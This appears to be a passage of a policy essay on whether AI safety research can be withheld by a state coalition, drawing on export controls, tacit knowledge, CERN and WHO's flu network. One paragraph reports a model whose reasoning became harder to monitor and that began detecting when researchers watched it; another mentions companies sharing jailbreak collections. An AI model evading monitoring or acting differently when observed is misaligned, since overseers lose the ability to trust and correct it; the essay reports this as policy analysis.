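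The declaration doesn't name China, but Beijing understood that it was the target. In *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, Tseng (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman who objected to "forming exclusive groupings". Tseng notes that the US Commerce Department released its rule on foreign data centers the same day.

That rule shows that denial depends little on membership. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, which had just signed the declaration, and to Indonesia, which had joined the Chinese organization. Well over a hundred countries are neither in Pax Silica nor on the American license list, and most of their companies can buy chips without a license. The United States withholds chips according to the risk that they will reach China.

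Washington would have to tie its licenses to membership to turn Pax Silica into a penalty on nonmembers, and it would also have to tie membership to rules for AI developers if the penalty were to serve safety. In November, however, its most concrete plans for cooperation on AI safety were with Beijing. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments planned to work out how to warn each other of dangerous incidents and to share methods of testing advanced systems, although their emergency channel wasn't yet working.

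## Safety research: what can be kept back and what cannot

The US government plans to share AI testing methods with the Chinese government while keeping its best chips from Chinese companies. These policies are more compatible than they seem, because a chip mainly helps its owner, while a method that prevents accidents also protects other countries.

Safety research is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and finding out when they don't. One project can produce several goods. For example, a company that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may publish a paper on the method, release the code and training examples, keep a private list of attacks that still get through, and employ people who know how to make the method work. Anyone applying the method also needs chips and a model.

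The paper is a public good, like the published method for the safety classifier, while members can withhold chips and hosted models fairly well. The other three parts fall in between:

| | Code and datasets | Records of attacks and failures | Unwritten know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder stop nonmembers? | Only before release | Yes, until someone passes them on | Yes, by refusing visits and training |
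| Law and the switch | The developer decides on release | Companies decide, within competition law | Laboratories choose whom to teach; states control visas |
| Leakage | Possibly complete after one copy | Possibly complete after one copy | Slow, as people change jobs |
| Replacement | Outsiders can rebuild them from the paper | Outsiders can find some attacks themselves | Practice on their own systems |
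| Cost of denial to members | Less safety abroad, fewer outside checks | Outsiders' systems stay open to known attacks | Less safety abroad, though experts save time |
| Can members take it back? | No | No | No |

A coalition can withhold much of what people need to use a published method. Some safety experiments require a lot of computing power because the models are large. Access to a company's own model matters less than it used to, since researchers can run many experiments on open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American models.

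### Why a published method isn't enough

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new gas laser spread from a Canadian defense laboratory to Britain. The Canadians first ran it in 1968, kept it secret for two years, and then published articles and welcomed visitors. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he had spoken to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one.

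Collins later gave an example of what the articles left out, in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. The laser needed a heavy capacitor. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, making the wire to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw that the capacitor sat in a metal frame close to the electrode.

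Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but haven't put into words. They can't always pass it on, even if they want to, because they may not know which details matter. For example, one British laboratory struggled to machine its electrodes to a precise mathematical curve. Another had filed them roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminum banister rail, both with complete success.

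Competition also made scientists less forthcoming. Scientists who said they were open with visitors would answer their questions but volunteer nothing. One told Collins that he gave "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

The help a laboratory needed depended partly on its existing expertise. Economists call the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge absorptive capacity, a term associated with Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. Suppose a free safety method is worth 8 to any state that can apply it fully. A state with experienced engineers might get 6 from the paper alone, and a state without them only 1. Training that made up the difference would be worth 2 to the first state and 7 to the second, enough to cover the second state's whole net cost of joining in the ten-state example. But the second state would also need more teaching, and it is less likely to build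 a dangerous model.

Teaching can also become congested. The British defense laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as it received more enquiries. One of the laser's inventors said lectures and conferences had stopped his own work on it for a year. A coalition could therefore offer training as a club good, but only to as many states as its experts have time to teach.

The laser is an imperfect guide to AI. Code that works on one computer usually works on another, so a company that releases its code passes on many details that a journal article would omit. Collins noted that a new experimental device was unusually well suited to showing his point. But users can't learn from code alone how to choose good training examples, or how to recognize that a model has only learned to pass the test. AISI's testers rely on that sort of judgment when they keep trying after a chatbot's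 first refusal.

Secrecy also does little to hold back outsiders who are nearly as skilled. A British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the laser no more than six months after the Canadians, apparently without having thought of the simpler one.

### The case for safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues argue in a March 2025 study that markets will supply too little AI safety because companies and states can free-ride on one another's work. States may also fear that a rival will spend its money on capability instead of safety.

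The study compares three ways countries can produce a global good. Some goods, such as phasing out gases that damage the ozone layer, depend on everyone's combined effort. Some, such as disease control, depend on the least careful participant, because a disease that one country fails to control can spread to the rest. Others need a single success, such as a mathematical technique for proving a system safe, which everyone could then use.

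These differences affect what a coalition loses by withholding safety research. If the world is only as safe as its most careless developer, denying that developer a safety method is the worst thing members could do. If safety depends instead on a single breakthrough, the difficulty is funding the work beforehand. Members could keep the result to themselves, but that would waste most of its value.

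Blomquist and colleagues have reservations about calling safety a global public good. If everyone is responsible for it, the few companies and states that build the most powerful systems may feel less responsible. Companies may also do less research if they have to pay for it and then give away the results.

Their reservation that matters most for a coalition is that some safety methods also make models more capable, which they call the "safety-capability paradox". They think filters for harmful content, incident procedures, auditing tools and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability. Work on reliability is harder to separate, and so is scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI on tasks too difficult or numerous for people to check. Making a model more reliable reduces accidents, but it also makes the model a better product and possibly a better weapon.

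### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem area by area, considering whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI systems, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm.

Two areas of safety research seem relatively suitable for cooperation between rivals. One is verification, which means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a developer used in training. The inspectors don't need to learn anything else. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of limited resolution. A rival might hide a flaw in a jointly designed checking device so that it could cheat later, but developing the device in public and paying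 people to find flaws would reduce that risk. The other area is shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These are suitable because they mostly record what both sides already know.

Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A rival could use a joint computing cluster to develop weapons, or tamper with it. Evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helped evaluators find out what it could do, and developers later built that instruction into some products. Testing for cyberattack skills may also require secret knowledge, unlike testing for biased answers.

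Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks and leave the benefits to later research. Their two safest areas, protocols and verification, are of limited use to a coalition that wants something to withhold. Protocols are safe to share largely because neither side learns much from them, so a state wouldn't lose much if members left it out. Verification is more useful, but mainly to states that already want an agreement and need to check that others are keeping it.

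China would also be hard to exclude from the research itself. In 2017 it overtook Britain as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and it remained first in the data through 2022. Most American papers had no foreign coauthor, but the joint ones gave Chinese researchers the kind of personal contact that the laser builders needed.

### What companies tell only each other

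Companies publish some safety findings and keep others within a small group. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model did something it shouldn't, had fallen from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra in an internal test of computer use. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor and that the model had begun to detect when researchers were watching it. Other developers can look for the same problems in their own models, but they can't learn from the two percentages alone how to get the same improvement.

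The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, runs a private channel for more sensitive information. Its director, Meserole (2026), told lawmakers in June that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since shared collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and better safety procedures, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge how much the companies tell one another.

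These records are a club good as long as none of the six companies leaks them. But the club's members are American companies, so a government doesn't get the records by joining a coalition of states. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes in an issue brief that developers may brief officials voluntarily, and it calls for clearer legal protections for sharing. The Forum also plans to try sharing with developers that aren't members. That makes sense if an attack on one company's model also works on others, because an outside developer's customers would otherwise remain exposed to an attack that the members already know about.

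Competition law allows some of this sharing. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement by US regulators that exchanging technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. That is a good precedent for sharing information about jailbreaks, but it doesn't necessarily cover an agreement to slow development. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord to meet regularly and set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests the accord could work as the antitrust waiver Dario Amodei had asked for. It also reports on a lawsuit accusing four developers of agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

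Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own standards body, without government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* says they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Trust may be a bigger obstacle than law. Shaya Zarkesh argued in a letter that Anthropic's safety standards may have little effect on companies that don't trust it or talk to it (*Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*, EconoTimes, December 2). Collins found something similar among the laser builders. The British defense laboratory shared freely because it was too far ahead of the universities to fear them, but the universities competed closely with one another and shared little. If AI developers behave the same way, they will share less as their models become more alike.

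### When withholding hurts the members

A coalition might still threaten to keep a safety method from states that refuse to join. Suppose an outsider runs a powerful AI system with a 10% chance each year of causing a serious accident. An accident would do 50 units of damage to the outsider and 10 to each of the nine members. The method would cut the yearly chance to 4%.

If the members withhold the method, the outsider loses 6% of 50, or 3 a year. The nine members lose 0.6 each, or 5.4 in total, so they lose nearly twice as much as the state they are trying to punish. The threat is also too weak to make the outsider join, because joining means a net loss of 7. Even a method that prevented every accident would be worth only 5 to the outsider, and the members would lose 9 by withholding it.

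A better method therefore strengthens the threat but raises the members' losses from carrying it out in the same proportion. If an accident cost the outsider 100 instead of 50, the perfect method would be worth 10 to the outsider, so it would join if it believed the threat. The nine members would then gain 27 a year from its contribution, so the threat would be worth making. But carrying out the threat would cost the members 9 a year, so p would be low, as it was for the threat to exclude the United States from joint research.

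The example assumes that the outsider would use the method if given access to it. If it wouldn't, withholding the method doesn't harm the members, but it doesn't threaten the outsider either.

States have sometimes shared safety technology even with enemies. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. The early locks were also simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

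### Methods that make dangerous systems easier to build

Sharing a safety method can backfire when the method also makes a system more useful. Suppose the outsider runs only one system because customers don't trust it. The method makes the system reliable enough to sell, so the outsider runs three, each with a 4% chance of an accident.

| | Systems | Expected accidents a year | Members' expected loss |
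|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 1 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| With the method | 3 | 0.12 | 10.8 |
| With the method and a limit of one system | 1 | 0.04 | 3.6 |

Each system is safer, but the members are worse off because there are more systems. In this example, sharing the method makes the members safer only if the outsider runs fewer than 2.5 times as many systems as before. The members would have an even stronger reason to refuse to share it if it helped the outsider build weapons.

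The threat to withhold is believable here because members protect themselves by carrying it out. They could also offer the method to any state that accepts a limit on its systems and lets inspectors check compliance. Members would want the state to accept, because that would cut their expected loss to 3.6. However, the limit removes the extra sales that made the method so attractive, leaving the state with only the 3 a year it gains from fewer accidents. Members would probably have to add another benefit to persuade the state.

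The coalition would also have to keep the method secret, which is hard if many researchers know it. Someone other than the developer would need to judge which methods are dangerous to share, since a company could claim a method is dangerous to protect its lead. Blomquist and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, "safety-washing", in which developers present an advance in capability as safety work.

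## Can a coalition hold together on knowledge that nobody can be denied?

A coalition that cares about AI safety will produce a lot of knowledge that it ought to publish. Pessimists think a coalition can't last if such knowledge is its main product. Their argument has three premises:

1. Safety knowledge is costly to produce.
2. Outsiders get it free.
3. A state that gets it free gains by staying out.

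If these premises are true of every state, each one waits for the others to pay, and the coalition shrinks or never forms. In the ten-state example with nothing to withhold, only four states contributed. But the premises may be true of only some states, and of published results but not everything else a research program produces.

### States that would pay anyway

One state may gain enough from research to pay for it alone. The American economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

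Suppose a safety method would be worth 100 to the largest of ten states, which runs most of the AI systems, and 20 to each of the others. A research team costs 10 and has a one-in-five chance of finding the method. The first team is worth 20 to the largest state, so that state funds it. Each further team is worth less, because it helps only if all the earlier ones fail.

| Team | Worth to the largest state | Worth to each small state | Small states needed to help pay |
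|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 20.0 | 4.0 | None |
| 4th | 10.2 | 2.0 | None |
| 5th | 8.2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 6th | 6.6 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 8th | 4.2 | 0.8 | 7 |

The largest state pays for four research teams by itself, which gives a 59% chance of success. Eight teams would be best for the ten states as a group and would raise the chance to 83%. So a privileged group does a good deal of research, but still less than would be best for the group as a whole.

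A fifth team is also fairly easy to fund. Two small states could pay 1 each, leaving 8 for the largest state. If either pulled out, the largest state would have to pay 9 for something worth 8.2 to it, so the team would never start. Neither small state can therefore free-ride on the other. An eighth team needs seven small states to agree, which is much harder.

Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to the great powers, which might fund safety work or enforce standards for their own benefit and help everyone else as a side effect. They warn that powers acting separately could intensify a race and undo some of these benefits. Another drawback is that the state funding the work chooses the questions. It may study attacks on its own banks and never test models in languages that few of its citizens speak.

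### Finding a method and applying it everywhere

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the distinction between goods that depend on everyone's combined effort, on a single success or on the least careful participant. In 1983 he imagined an island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so nobody gains by building higher than that. Scott Barrett later used the distinction to sort global problems. For example, one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, but eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it.

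Discovering a safety method is mostly a best-effort good, because one successful team is enough. Additional teams still help, as in the table, because nobody knows in advance which team will succeed. Some safety research, such as looking for ways around a model's safeguards, depends on combined effort throughout, because each tester may find a few that the others missed.

Applying a method everywhere is closer to a weakest-effort good, at least if one careless developer could cause an accident that harms every country. Free-riding is then less tempting, because a state that neglects the method loses the benefit too. Suppose applying it costs each of ten states 10, and each gains 30 if all ten apply it and nothing otherwise. A state that is sure the other nine will apply the method gains a net 20 by applying it too.

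A state will apply the method only if it is confident enough that the other nine will too. If each of them is 95% likely to apply it, there is a 63% chance that all nine will, and the state can expect a benefit of 18.9 for a cost of 10. If each is only 88% likely, the expected benefit falls to 9.5, which is less than the cost, so the state does not apply the method.

When a state lacks money or skill, the others can provide them, as richer countries did in the campaign against smallpox. Such aid won't sway a state that could apply the method but would rather move fast. A careless developer may also earn a lot of money before it has an accident, and it may never have one. So the hopeful result applies only to states that fear an accident more than they want a lead in AI.

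### What members get besides the results

Olson's solution to free-riding was the selective incentive, a benefit that goes only to those who contribute. The American Medical Association, for instance, lobbied for all doctors, but it also published a journal and helped its members with malpractice suits. A doctor might join for those services even if he would benefit from the lobbying without joining.

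Economists later added the theory of joint products, in which one activity produces both a public and a private benefit. A state that helps run a safety laboratory gets the same published papers as everyone else, but its engineers learn tacit skills there, its officials hear results early, and it has a say in what the laboratory studies next. It may also gain contracts and a reputation for competence.

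Some joint products have an advantage over the penalties in earlier sections, because members don't have to carry out a threat. A state that sends no engineers to the laboratory has no engineers who trained there, so the chance of denial, p in the joining condition, is close to 1.

These benefits are easy to exaggerate, though. A company that wins a contract for 10 million and spends 9 million fulfilling it gains 1 million, plus whatever it learns. A state will stay only if it values the benefits more than the dues it would save by leaving.

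### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, gives away its main product, research results, and still collects dues. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. According to CERN's *Member States*, 25 countries are full members and 11 are associates, which pay lower dues and receive fewer benefits.

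CERN's Convention requires the Council, where each member state has one vote, to base dues on each country's average net national income over three years. The Council can cap the largest shares and reduce the dues of poorer members. A state that joins late has to help pay for the machines that earlier members have already bought, and CERN uses this money to lower the earlier members' dues. A state therefore saves less than it might expect by waiting until others have built the laboratory.

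For 2026, CERN set members' dues at CHF 1,232 million in total. Members get access to jobs and contracts, and CERN tracks each country's share of them. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* calls a country "poorly balanced" if its share of supply contracts is smaller than its share of the dues. Evrard (2025), in *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*, gives a similar ratio for staff, in which 1 means a country's share of the staff matches its share of the budget.

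| Member | Dues in 2026, CHF million | Share of dues | Staff ratio, 2024 | Supply contracts, from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 252 | 20.4% | 0.30 | Poorly balanced |
| United Kingdom | 186 | 15.1% | 0.49 | Poorly balanced |
| France | 160 | 13.0% | 2.72 | Well balanced |
| Italy | 119 | 9.6% | 1.28 | Well balanced |
| Netherlands | 62 | 5.1% | 0.48 | Poorly balanced |
| Switzerland | 47 | 3.8% | 2.08 | Well balanced |
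| Estonia | 2 | 0.2% | 0.27 | Well balanced |

CERN restricts access to both contracts and jobs. Bellini-Devictor (2024) listed "Tenders open to Member States only" among its procurement principles, although firms from associate states can also bid. In a recent job advertisement, *Procurement and Contracts Officer*, CERN accepts only nationals of member and associate states. It excludes applicants from Croatia, Cyprus, Latvia, Lithuania and Pakistan because those associates have reached the ceilings in their agreements.

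CERN also has a rule that helps poorly balanced members win contracts. For supply contracts above CHF 100,000, a bidder whose goods come from such a country may match the lowest price if its own bid was no more than 20% higher (CERN, 2023). If the lowest bid is CHF 1 million, a Dutch company that bid CHF 1.15 million could cut its price to CHF 1 million and win the contract.

Chile became an associate member of CERN in April 2026, although its researchers had worked with CERN under a cooperation agreement since 1991 and already took part in several of the main experiments. According to CERN (2026), Chileans can now apply for limited-duration staff positions, Chilean companies can bid for contracts, and the government has a representative on the Council. Since Chile already had access to the science, it presumably joined in large part for these benefits.

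Jobs and contracts alone don't explain why Germany stays. It pays a fifth of the dues but gets about 6% of the staff posts and less than its share of supply contracts. German governments apparently also value the research itself, their influence over it or their standing as a scientific power. Membership is cheap too, at about CHF 3 a year for each person in Germany.

But members do care about their returns. Evrard's slides, which present the view of CERN's staff association, quote the director-general as saying that the support of several poorly balanced members "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns". That support includes money for CERN's next large accelerator. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that the members aim to be ready to decide on it by 2028, so countries that want more jobs have some leverage now.

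Outsiders get a great deal from CERN. At the end of 2023, 2,007 of its users worked at American institutions, more than for any member state (CERN, 2024). The United States is only an observer, with no vote and no membership dues. But it isn't a pure free rider, because institutes taking part in the major experiments sign agreements setting out the money and equipment each will provide, according to CERN. CERN can therefore require contributions from institutes that work on an experiment, even though it can't charge for reading the results.

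The comparison with AI has limits, because CERN does no military research and discoveries such as the Higgs boson don't give any company an advantage over its competitors. A joint AI laboratory would sometimes find a safety method that also made models more capable, and its members would argue over whether to publish it. They would probably find it easier to agree if they limited the laboratory to subjects such as verification.

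### The influenza network

Even when knowledge benefits everyone, a state may stop contributing if it thinks others get too much of the benefit. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a network of laboratories that collect influenza viruses from many countries. Scientists monitor the viruses for dangerous changes, and companies use them to develop vaccines.

In early 2007, Indonesia announced that it would stop sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu. It had more confirmed human cases and deaths from the virus than any other country, so its samples were especially valuable. *The 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* describes Indonesia's complaint that WHO passed samples to companies, which then developed and patented vaccines that the country couldn't buy. ASIL quotes Indonesia's position that it would share samples only if every country had an equal opportunity to get vaccines and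 antivirals in a pandemic.

Indonesia agreed in February 2007 to resume sharing, but the dispute continued. A major meeting that November failed to settle it, though Indonesian officials later said participants had acknowledged a "breakdown of trust", according to CIDRAP's *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses*. Negotiators reached a settlement in April 2011, and WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework* records that all member states adopted it the following month.

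The settlement puts virus sharing and benefit sharing on an equal footing. Companies that use the network now pay a total of $28 million a year, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. WHO spends most of the money helping countries prepare for a pandemic. Manufacturers also sign contracts promising WHO part of their future pandemic vaccine production, which WHO would send to countries in need. By 2026, WHO had collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and secured about 11% of future production, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*.

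So the network kept its public benefit and added private ones. Companies pay for using it, and a country that sends samples has a better claim to something in return. But the most valuable promise, a share of pandemic vaccines, is still untested. If vaccine makers produced a billion doses in the first months of a pandemic, WHO would be due about 110 million of them. The governments of the countries where the vaccines are made might want those doses for their own citizens first.

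Indonesia's leverage also depended on the virus sample being a physical object it could keep in a freezer. Scientists can now do much of the work from a genetic sequence, which is a file. WHO members have been trying to negotiate a similar exchange for other dangerous pathogens, as an annex to the Pandemic Agreement of 2025. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want to let people use the sequences anonymously. Nobody could then ask the companies that used a sequence for vaccines in return. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), the negotiators were still at work in November 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027.

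An AI coalition could have the same dispute over incident reports. A government might report in detail how a foreign model failed in its hospitals, and the developer might then use the report to improve a product that those hospitals can't afford. The government could respond by refusing to send the next report. Members could prevent this by promising reporting states something in return, such as cheap access to the repaired model. They would have to agree on the terms before the reports became public, because a published report gives its source no more leverage than a published sequence does.

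### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a public good that states already support together in AI safety. It reviews what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks, and anyone can read it. The second edition, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, came out in February 2026.

Britain does much of the work of organizing the International AI Safety Report. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that the British government commissioned the report and that the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat. More than 100 independent experts wrote it. This looks like a privileged group, in which one state values the report enough to organize it for the rest. The arrangement works as long as Britain stays interested, but a future British government might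 lose interest.

Other governments contribute very little and make no commitments. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India and the European Union, nominated people to an advisory panel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the panel gave only technical feedback and doesn't endorse any particular policy. Taking part gives a government a chance to correct the text before others read it, which is a small example of a joint product.

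The United States backed the report's first edition but declined to back the second. Politics explains this decision better than free-riding in the usual sense, because taking part required so little that staying out saved the country almost nothing. The experts finished their work anyway, and American officials can read it like everyone else. But the report lost some authority, because readers can no longer assume that the government of the leading AI power accepts it as a fair account of the evidence.

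States with opposed interests will evidently meet when the obligations are light. In July 2026, the United Nations held the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Attendance at such meetings is weak evidence of which governments would accept limits on their own companies.

### Producing research and holding back development

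The pessimistic argument overstates the problem for coalitions that produce research. Suppose a joint laboratory costs 20 a year and ten states split the cost equally. Its published results are worth 3 a year to every state, and training, early knowledge and contracts are worth another 2.5 to each member. A state that leaves can still read the results, but it loses the 2.5 and saves only its dues of 2, so it is better off staying.

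The laboratory could lose two members, because the eight left would each pay 2.5, exactly what membership is worth. A third departure would raise the dues to about 2.9, and more members would want to leave. The group would shrink until only four were left, each paying 5. They would stay, because one more departure would close the laboratory and they would lose the results as well.

A coalition that restrains AI development requires much more of its members than the laboratory does. In the original ten-state example, joining had a net cost of 7 a year. Membership benefits of 2.5, which were enough to hold the laboratory together, would cover little more than a third of that.

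Departures also do more damage to an agreement to hold back than to a shared laboratory. When the first member leaves the laboratory, the others each pay about 0.2 more. When a state leaves an agreement to hold back, each remaining member loses the 3 it was getting from that state's restraint. The remaining members' companies may also lose customers if the departing state's companies go on to release better products. Blomquist and colleagues warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. A state could then gain by staying out because others had joined, so the third premise is truer of restraint than of research.

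Restraint is also harder to check than payment. CERN knows at once when a government hasn't paid, and under the Convention a member loses its vote when its debts exceed about two years' dues. Nothing similar alerts the other members when a government secretly lets a company train a forbidden model, so they would need inspectors, or chips that report how their owners use them.

A research coalition might still make restraint easier to negotiate later. It could develop ways of checking compliance, and its findings might persuade governments that an accident would harm them more than they had thought. Governments did something like this with the ozone layer in 1985, when they signed the Vienna Convention, which mainly committed them to research and exchanging information. Two years later they negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of harmful gases. But the Protocol also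 restricted trade in those gases with countries that stayed out, so governments didn't rely on shared knowledge alone to make states join.
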